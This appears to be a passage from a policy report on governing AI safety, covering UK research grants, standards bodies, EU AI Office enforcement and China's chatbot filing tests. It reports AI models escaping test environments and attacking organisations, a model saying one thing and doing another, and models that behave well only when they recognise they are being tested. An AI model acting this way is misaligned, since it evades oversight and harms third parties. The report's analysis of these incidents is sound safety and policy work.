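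Ministers announced the awards on 20 February 2026, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was three months after the planned decision date and almost seven months after the launch, although successful applicants may have heard earlier. The institute pays grants monthly in arrears, after a team reports on its milestones, so teams have to cover their costs first.

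One of the grants helped pay for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in September 2026, nearly 14 months after the call opened. The paper examined a popular method for giving models good motives. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text and later on examples of how to behave, but the examples can't cover every situation. In midtraining, developers add a stage in between, where they train the model on many documents describing the principles it should follow. They hope it will then apply those principles in situations the examples left out.

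The researchers built an artificial world in which a model sends out trading ships and can either follow a charter of ethical rules or maximise profit. They trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When they then tested it on choices where the motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, yet in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

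They also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. Midtraining raised the model's compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%, which would still be poor for a safety rule. Baines and colleagues concluded that public evidence does not justify confidence that midtraining solves the central problems of aligning powerful models.

In both this finding and the one about Mythos 5, a model gave the right answer when asked and then acted differently. UK AISI observed this in leading commercial models, after a real accident, but could not alter the training to find the cause. The grant-funded team could retrain its models from an early stage and show that a few examples were enough to make them act differently from their answers, but it could not tell whether anything similar had happened to Mythos 5. Baines and colleagues say that their version of midtraining probably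 differs from the leading companies', because the companies do not publish enough for outsiders to copy it.

### What grants buy, and what they do not

The best reason to fund outside research is that it reaches people a government could not hire. The Alignment Project's grants went to teams in eight countries. The recipients include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who are applying their work on how rules and incentives shape behaviour to AI systems. Professors at those universities are unlikely to move to a British government institute that caps most of its salaries. A funder can also try several approaches at once, which is useful when nobody knows what will work.

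A public fund can also attract money from other sources. The Alignment Project started with just over £15 million and reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Even the starting sum was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of this work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment projects in the previous year. Accepting money from AI companies creates a conflict of interest, because the research may find fault with their methods. The midtraining paper was published even though it criticized a prominent method, but it is only one example.

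Comparing budgets makes grants look cheaper than they are. Canada's institute started with a small fraction of UK AISI's yearly budget, but it draws on expertise that Canada's universities and research institutes had already built up. The Alignment Project's costs are also hard to separate from those of UK AISI, whose staff sifted the applications and advise the recipients.

The claim that grant funding withstands staff losses better than in-house research rests mostly on reasoning so far. If a state lab loses its best five people, it may have to abandon a line of work, whereas sixty separate teams will not all lose their leaders at once. But a grant scheme can stop for other reasons. In February the British government said that a second round of the Alignment Project was coming, and UK AISI later gave the date as summer 2026. By August the scheme's page, UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment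 Project*, described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The first sixty teams kept their money, but researchers who had waited for the second round could not apply for it.

Slowness is a fair criticism of large funding calls. UK AISI published its explanation of the July accident within about four months, whereas the Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to announce its awards, and the midtraining paper appeared about seven months after that. Newer open models had come out in the meantime, and UK AISI was already testing GLM-5.2 in July 2026, two months before the paper on GLM-4.5-Air was published. A scheme can be quicker if it takes applications continuously. The Challenge Fund's published timings add up to at most about ten weeks from application to decision, if the institute keeps to them.

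Money can solve a shortage of computing power. When the Alignment Project opened, CIFAR told Canadian researchers that it included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. Baines and colleagues trained models with up to 110 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most university groups could not afford to train models nearly that large.

Paying academics to do safety research does not guarantee them access to the models. They can study models that are already on sale, and the Vector Institute in Toronto used Canadian funding to compare 11 of the leading ones. But they rarely see a model before its release, and sometimes they can't use it afterwards. In June 2026 OpenAI confined the limited release of a new model to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Anthropic had shut off two of its models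 for everyone because it could not reliably enforce an American ban on foreign users. UK AISI also lost access to new models that September, as Kelly reported, but unlike a university professor, it had a minister who could lobby Washington to restore it.

A government that only funds research therefore learns less about what is coming, and usually learns it only when everyone else does. Canada has partly made up for this through its allies. In October 2026 it renewed its partnership with Britain, in a statement that describes the partnership as combining Canadian research strength with British expertise in testing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) promises regular exchanges about frontier models, with sensitive reports shared through channels within the Five Eyes intelligence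 alliance. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and joint evaluations. This should help Canadian ministers, but they will depend on what Britain knows and is free to share.

### Can a funder without technical staff choose well?

A ministry with no AI scientists can still pick sound projects if it relies on outside experts, as governments do in most fields of science. Canada's ministry lets CIFAR choose investigator-led projects. Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto direct CIFAR's programme, and a council of researchers meets monthly to advise it.

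In a small field, the best judges of research proposals are often also the best applicants. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, is an expert adviser to the Alignment Project, which gave a grant to LawZero, the non-profit he founded. The advisers' stated job is to guide the fund's direction, and UK AISI says the reviewers and the moderation board assessed the full proposals, so the grant is not evidence of favouritism. But a funder with its own experts can more easily notice when a respected community is backing its own favourite ideas.

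Outside experts are also less useful for deciding what the government needs to know. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that CIFAR's programme would begin with current and emerging risks and leave the long-term threat to humanity's survival for later. That choice may have been reasonable, but it was a decision about public priorities as well as science. Some urgent questions also come from confidential work. In the first days after the accident, only UK AISI and the developers could have proposed a study of Mythos 5's reasoning, because nobody else had the transcripts.

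It is too early to compare the results. Most of the Alignment Project's teams had held their grants for less than a year by December 2026, and a good paper does not show that the reviewers made the best choice among 800 applications. The British process does suggest that technical staff can turn a worry about real models into a question academics can answer, help applicants improve their plans, and tell ministers what a result means. This work takes far fewer people than a full research lab. The Canadian AI Safety Institute already has some expertise of this kind, and in July 2026 its *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page carried its first guidance for evaluators, on what they should report about their tests.

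## What can a standards body do that a testing team cannot?

Readers could compare results from different laboratories more easily if every evaluator followed Canada's guidance on what to report about a test. Comparison is hard while each team chooses its own limits and tools. Guidance like this becomes a technical standard when a recognised body adopts it as an agreed way to measure, build or manage something. A testing team learns only about the models it can access, but a standards body doesn't need access to any model because it writes instructions that thousands of companies and testers can follow themselves.

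### From proposal to publication

Most standards start when somebody proposes a subject. The members of a standards organisation, often national standards bodies, agree on the scope and assign the drafting to a committee. Experts from companies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups write a draft. The organisation circulates it for comment, the committee works through the replies, and the members vote. They aim for consensus, which here means that no important group maintains a serious objection, even if some dislike the text. The committee reviews the standard every few years and confirms, revises or withdraws it.

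The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to bring a standard from proposal to publication. European standards have taken six years on average, and in October 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

A European standard that supports a law goes through extra steps before and after drafting. The European Commission explained these steps in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a formal request to one or more of three recognised organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC, which handle AI, are private bodies. Commission officials attend their meetings and advise on the law, but do not draft the standards. When the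 organisations deliver a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This "harmonised standard" has legal effects only after the reference is published.

The first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act took more than three years. EN 18286 describes a quality management system for companies that provide high-risk AI, meaning AI that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, for example in hiring or policing. The Commission made its original request in May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, according to their announcement *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology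 rules, gives 14 October as the date of its legal effect.

### Tests, companies and products

A measurement standard describes how to test something. NIST, the American standards agency, released such a guideline in draft, AI 200-2, in summer 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to build tests for their own aims, instead of all relying on one test. NIST took public comments until 6 October.

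Management standards cover how a company runs a process, such as who approves a release and what records staff keep. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. An auditor can certify a company against it without testing any of the company's models, so a certificate is evidence about the company's processes and only indirectly about its products.

A product requirement applies to the AI system itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards, and several of these, including logging, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, concern product requirements. A logging standard, for example, might require a hiring system to keep records detailed enough for someone to trace why it rejected an applicant.

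EN 18286 is a management standard, even though it supports a law about products. The Commission considered accepting ISO/IEC 42001 instead, which could have saved years, but refused because that standard rests on a different idea of risk from the AI Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage its own uncertainty very well and still treat job applicants unfairly. BSI (2026), the British standards body, also found that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality standard, includes the strategy for legal compliance that the Act requires.

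### How a voluntary document gains force

A standard is voluntary, but it gains force when somebody with power over a company adopts it. A government department can decide to buy only from certified suppliers. A hospital can write the standard into its contract with a software company, so that ignoring the standard breaks the contract. After an accident, a court can compare a developer's conduct with the standard's recommendations when deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* advertises lower liability exposure as a benefit of the new European standard, but BSI sells the document, and the standard is only a few months old.

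The EU gives standards more force through the "presumption of conformity". Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act requires the company to have a quality management system but leaves out most of the detail. If the company follows the standard EN 18286, the authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, and an official who disagrees has to prove otherwise. The company can comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements. The presumption applies only to what the standard covers, so each harmonised standard for the Act will have an annex that matches its clauses to the law.

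This makes a committee's text close to legislation. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest justified disclosing those in the case. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes have no such status, because a standard has no legal effect until a reference to it appears in the Official Journal. People outside the committee can therefore read the rules that bind companies without having access to the discussions that produced them.

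### Late standards and postponed duties

The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The Commission had originally asked for the standards by April 2025. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced emergency measures to speed up their work (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts already on the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If public comment on a draft was favourable, members would skip the final vote, and any remaining comments would wait for the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Even with these measures, the target was the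 last quarter of 2026, after the duties were due to start.

The EU therefore postponed the duties through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. Rules for certain high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The amendment's preamble, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites both late standards and member states' delays in setting up supervision and conformity checks.

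The AI Act had not made these duties conditional on finished standards. But companies had expected a clear way to comply, so enforcing the law without one became politically difficult, and a private committee's schedule ended up shaping the law's timetable. The Commission could have written "common specifications" itself, as the Act allows when standards fall short. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance.

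The problem is wider than AI. The Commission's single market strategy lists delays in standard-setting among the ten worst barriers to trade within the EU, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, adds that the existing law on standards has adapted poorly to fast-moving technology, particularly software. The Commission's October proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications instead. The AI committee is likely to get more work. The Digital Omnibus (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and older product laws together.

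### The faster Code of Practice

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the EU used a different process. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice and invited nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups to comment. The work took a little over nine months, from the end of September 2024 to the publication of the final text on 10 July 2025. The experts decided what went in, so they did not need to reach consensus as a standards committee does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

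The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. It is a voluntary way to meet the Act's obligations, and signatories do not get the presumption of conformity, even though the Commission has endorsed the code. The obligations themselves are binding, and the EU AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The code also left some questions open. In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define who in the company is responsible for severe risks, and they have to divide that responsibility into four parts: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance. In October 2026, 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of what this commitment means and what companies should do first. It analyses the wording, draws on practice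 in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist. A standards committee might have settled these details before publication, or it might still not have agreed on them.

The speed at which the code was written is still impressive, but the comparison slightly overstates the achievement, because the code was written for a small number of large developers. The high-risk standards have to work for hospitals, banks, police forces and the many firms that supply them.

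### American measurement work in 2026

Private organisations write most American standards. NIST supports them with research, guidelines and, since March 2025, "zero drafts", which are preliminary texts that NIST prepares with public input and offers to standards organisations as a starting point. The first two topics are testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets.

In January 2026 US CAISI published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, and in February it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed further tasks for CAISI, such as developing technical standards for high-security AI data centres and guidelines for federal agencies that want to run their own evaluations.

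In July a different part of NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary testing service for developers. It addresses contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions, inflating its score. Organisations with unpublished data give NIST a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests without releasing the data. The initial tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026).

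The programme began with three tests and results from only one model. NIST wants hundreds of tests eventually, and a public leaderboard that gives the uncertainty of each score. NIST's (2026) road map has four phases but no dates, because progress depends on capacity and on how many organisations take part. The initial tests measure how well models do useful work, so they reveal little about severe risks. The method could still be used to test for those risks, since a test of dangerous knowledge also loses its value once models have trained on the answers.

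### What a standard adds to a test

UK AISI can examine only a few leading models in depth, while EN 18286 is open to every company that provides high-risk AI in the EU, including small suppliers that no government testing team would visit. Each additional company that uses the standard costs the public very little, because the company does most of the work of applying it.

Standards can also make tests repeatable. Another laboratory testing Mythos Preview with half of UK AISI's token budget might have reported weaker performance, and both results would have been correct. A measurement standard could fix the budget, or at least require testers to report it. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards already includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

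A standards committee does not need early access to anyone's model. When the White House interrupted British testing in September 2026, it had no comparable way to stop a European committee from writing about record-keeping. But somebody has to test strong models to find out what is worth standardising. UK AISI tightened its rules on internet access only after models had misused that access, and a committee with no experience of such tests could easily have overlooked the danger. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an expert workshop whose participants suggested that safety institutes could both evaluate models and develop standards.

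### Slow committees, large firms and weak measurements

Six years is a long time in a field where open models have been catching up with closed ones in less than a year, at least at hacking. Cutting the average to four years would not help much. A standard built around one test, such as UK AISI's Zero Energy range, could be useless by the time members approved it.

Defenders of standards can answer that some of what standards cover changes more slowly than models do. For example, a company needs to decide who can stop a release, whatever it is releasing. A measurement standard can also set the method and let testers update the tasks, which is roughly NIST's approach in AI 200-2. This argument is weaker for product requirements such as robustness, because a committee has to decide how much is enough and may have to revise the figure often.

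Large companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few such companies dominated the European AI committee. The Commission replied that more than half of the committee's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities and universities. That figure comes from a questionnaire among committee members. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Outsiders therefore can't properly check either claim, which supports the group's complaint about secrecy more than its complaint about dominance.

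Other interests do have some influence. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and ANEC, the consumers' organisation, has experts in every working group. The EU helps to fund this, with an average of €1.37 million a year for ANEC's work on standards of all kinds. But the funding has not solved the problem. In December 2026, the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, from SBS and two other business groups, still asked for a stronger voice for small firms. Faster procedures could make things worse for organisations with few staff. ANEC has warned that speed must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*.

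The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration because the Commission monitors the committees and reviews their work before approving it, but she urged the Commission to press the committees for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Her office had pointed out at the start that the private organisations would have to make choices about fundamental rights as well as technical matters. Better procedures make those choices easier to inspect, but engineers and company experts still make many of them.

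Giving the work to a government agency would expose it to political pressure instead. NIST describes itself as a neutral convener of organisations that disagree, but its task list for 2026 included removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Since an executive order of 29 September, NIST has also been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, which is awkward for an agency whose work depends on exact definitions.

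A committee can also agree on a test that measures the wrong thing. A vote cannot settle, for example, whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. NIST still lists the science of measuring AI among the things it has to help develop. An early standard can be useful if it requires testers to report their methods and uncertainty. It is riskier if it sets a pass mark with legal force, because the authorities would then have to presume that a model which passed a poor test was lawful. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw its legal effect. But somebody has to notice the flaw first, and those who test the newest models are the most likely to do so.

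## How does a regulator that also tests models work?

The EU AI Office enforces the European Union's law on general-purpose AI models and can also test them. It can demand a developer's documents, order changes to a model and, in an extreme case, force the model off the European market. China's internet regulator gets involved earlier, because Chinese companies have to pass a test before they can offer a chatbot to the public.

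### A small safety unit in a large department

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital department, and its powers legally belong to the Commission. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that this avoids a weakness of the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce at different speeds.

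Only one of the office's six units is devoted to AI safety. The others deal with regulation and compliance, robotics, innovation, health, and uses of AI for the public good, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. By June 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 31 July the Commission announced that 38 more people would monitor AI companies (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). UK AISI, which doesn't enforce any law, has a technical team larger than the safety unit.

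The office was slow to build even this much. The EU's budget for 2021 to 2027 had no additional money for it when the Commission planned it in early 2024, according to Euronews (2024). The safety unit had no head for its first year and a half, until Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, took the post in December 2025, and the office still lacked a lead scientific adviser then (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). At least two of the office's staff had left for the British institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Meanwhile, the office's work has grown. Since 2 August 2026 it has also supervised AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, under the Digital Omnibus.

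Much of the technical work therefore goes to contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots. Five lots each cover one type of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, wider social harms, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN lot with SecureBio and SaferAI. Over three years, they will work out how an attacker might use a model, build tests for those scenarios, and assess frontier models for the office, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).

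The office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for two years. Most are academics. A simple majority of the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which can lead the office to use its legal powers. A third of the members can authorise a request for information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The advisers and the contractors come from the same small field. For example, panel member Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, one of the contractors.

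### The powers, from a question to a fine

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have this risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. Once a developer knows it is developing such a model, it must notify the Commission. It must also assess and reduce the risks.

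Companies have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026.

The Commission can start by requesting information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incomplete or misleading answers. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent. It can also interview the developer's staff during an investigation, and it has a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

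If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), issued in July, sets out what the Commission can ask for, including the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. Testers can ask to inspect and alter the system while using it, and to have every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the testers asked.

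On paper, this goes well beyond what UK AISI gets, since its researchers had no detailed information about Mythos 5's training. An EU evaluator could demand the documents and the model, and the company could be fined for refusing.

When the Commission appoints an outside expert to test models, the regulation also requires it to consider whether the expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it could rule out some of the best candidates, because developers hire outside testers too. Christoph already considered the pool of qualified evaluators very small.

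Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so a regulator that could not test models, or pay someone to do it, could not use that power. The company can also offer to fix the problem itself, and the Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter.

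The July regulation lets the Commission take interim measures without an evaluation when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points to a breach of the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The cap is the same for withholding information or access as for breaking the Act's other rules, though Christoph gives 1% for withholding. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

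The office's formal powers are for cases where informal compliance talks fail. In its explanation of what changed on 2 August, the European Commission calls these talks the "first tool of choice" and says that the office will hold more of them. Companies that signed the Code of Practice can expect fewer and less detailed requests than those that did not.

### The first four months

The office's first enforcement cases came from two accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission was talking to both companies by 31 July, two days before it gained the power to compel them to answer (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

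By early September the Commission had sent its first formal requests, on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. In October she said the requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

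She did not name the companies then either, but Euronews did. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both given the office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. They had not opened when Stanciuc (2026) wrote *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* two days later. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. In these two cases, then, the office had used only its power to request information.

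### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish the companies for these accidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced by Springlex, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Both accidents happened during tests. The lawyers argue that if the models were not yet on the market, they were not general-purpose models under the Act, and the duties for such models did not apply.

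According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could reply that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. The Act's wording gives this argument some support. Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use, and the duty to notify the Commission can begin before a model is finished. An exemption for all development would be odd given these duties.

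The lawyers' reading of the definition is plainer, though, and a court might well prefer it. A lot may depend on which models were involved, because the exclusion covers work done "before" a model reaches the market. That fits an unreleased model much better than one the company was already selling and testing again. Both companies also disclosed their accidents before 2 August, so they could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for something they did before its power to fine began.

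The outcome matters beyond these two cases because UK AISI's most useful work has been on models that the public could not yet buy. If the exemption is as wide as the lawyers say, the EU's powers would be weakest at that same stage, and the Act would not cover a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory until the company decided to sell the result.

### China: pass first, then launch

China regulates the service a company offers to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this includes almost any public chatbot.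 The filing works like a licence, because a company cannot lawfully launch the service without completing it.

The company runs the first tests itself or hires someone to run them. It works from a document on basic security requirements that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

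For the main test, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a separate set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of those it is asked. A model that refused everything would pass both tests, so a third set contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these. The company must also sample its training data and drop any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

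The results go to the CAC's provincial office and then to the central administration in Beijing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also putting batches of their own questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. One company failed at first, could not find out exactly why, and needed months of guesswork and adjustment to pass. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing. A company that builds its product on a model someone else has filed usually needs only a simpler local registration.

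The 2024 document mentions biological weapons, malware and models that deceive people or copy themselves as dangers that companies should bear in mind, but it sets no test for any of them. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company whose agent escaped during an internal test would therefore be outside the filing system, much as OpenAI and Anthropic may be outside the EU's Act. China's general cybersecurity law would still apply.

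### The two systems compared

| | EU AI Office | Cyberspace Administration of China |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer; then, if needed, the office or experts it appoints | The company or a firm it hires; then officials |
| When | When the office has legal grounds, which may be after release | Before the public launch |
| Against what threshold | No pass mark; stricter duties are presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Fixed scores, such as 90% acceptable answers (2024 document) |
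| Consequence | Orders to reduce risk, withdrawal or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No lawful launch without a filing; officials can order a service suspended |

The Chinese threshold is much easier to apply. Officials can check the scores of hundreds of services, including those of small companies, and the burden is on the company because it cannot launch until it passes. But the company writes most of the questions itself and knows the pass mark, so it can train a model to score 90% without making it safer in any other respect.

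The EU has no comparable score, so its officials have to decide whether a particular model raises a serious concern and defend that decision against a company that can afford very good lawyers. Case-by-case judgment suits risks that nobody knows how to measure well, and it lets the office change its tests as models change. But each decision takes far more expertise, which is difficult for a safety unit of about 40 people. The Act also doesn't generally require the Commission to approve a model before release, so the office may find a problem only after millions of people are using the model.

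### Have legal powers produced anything that asking politely did not?

The best European evidence comes from the autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over what they chose to, and the office decided that it was not enough. Both companies then replied to formal requests that carried the threat of a fine, so the law at least got the office another round of answers. The replies are not public, so nobody outside the Commission and the companies can tell whether they contained anything important.

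The case of Mythos is harder to interpret. The EU tried for months to get access to the model before Anthropic agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. That was about two months before the Commission could have demanded it. Anthropic may have agreed because it knew that refusal would soon be expensive. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory in August where it was necessary. But Anthropic may have had other reasons. UK AISI, a trusted team with something to offer the developer, had already tested the model in April, before the EU got access, even though the EU had a law about to take effect.

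China offers clearer evidence that legal power changes models. The company that failed its first test had to alter its product, and it would have had little reason to do so if officials had only asked for its cooperation. But as far as is known, the CAC has mostly obtained control over what chatbots say, especially about politics. This is evidence that a regulator can make companies meet whatever standard it sets. There is little evidence on whether the same method would work for a risk such as loss of control, because nobody has a reliable set of questions to test for it.

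Legal powers might also protect the EU from an interruption like the one Britain suffered in September. The Commission could fine a company 3% of its turnover for refusing a formal request. But President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, and the Commission has to consider the risk of tariffs before it fines another American company.

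Four months is also very little time for a regulator. The EU's law on large online platforms took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. According to Christoph, none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year, but the platforms began to take the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions.

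## Should testing and enforcement sit in separate bodies?

The EU AI Office can test a model and then order its developer to change it. UK AISI also tests models, but no British body can order such changes, and British politicians spent the autumn of 2026 debating how to address this gap. The campaign group ControlAI proposes making UK AISI the regulator, and has proposed the same for the American institute. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that UK AISI be an independent technical body and never become a regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a single AI regulator that sets policy, monitors performance and enforces the rules.

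### The case for keeping them apart

Supporters of separation usually argue first that a developer will show less to a tester that is also the regulator, because an embarrassing result could become evidence for a fine. Aviation offers some support for this. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, invited pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots were reluctant, so the following year NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports and removing the names. UK AISI, which is also not a regulator, has had similar cooperation from developers. They switch off their filters for it, and Anthropic gave it Mythos Preview well before it gave the EU access.

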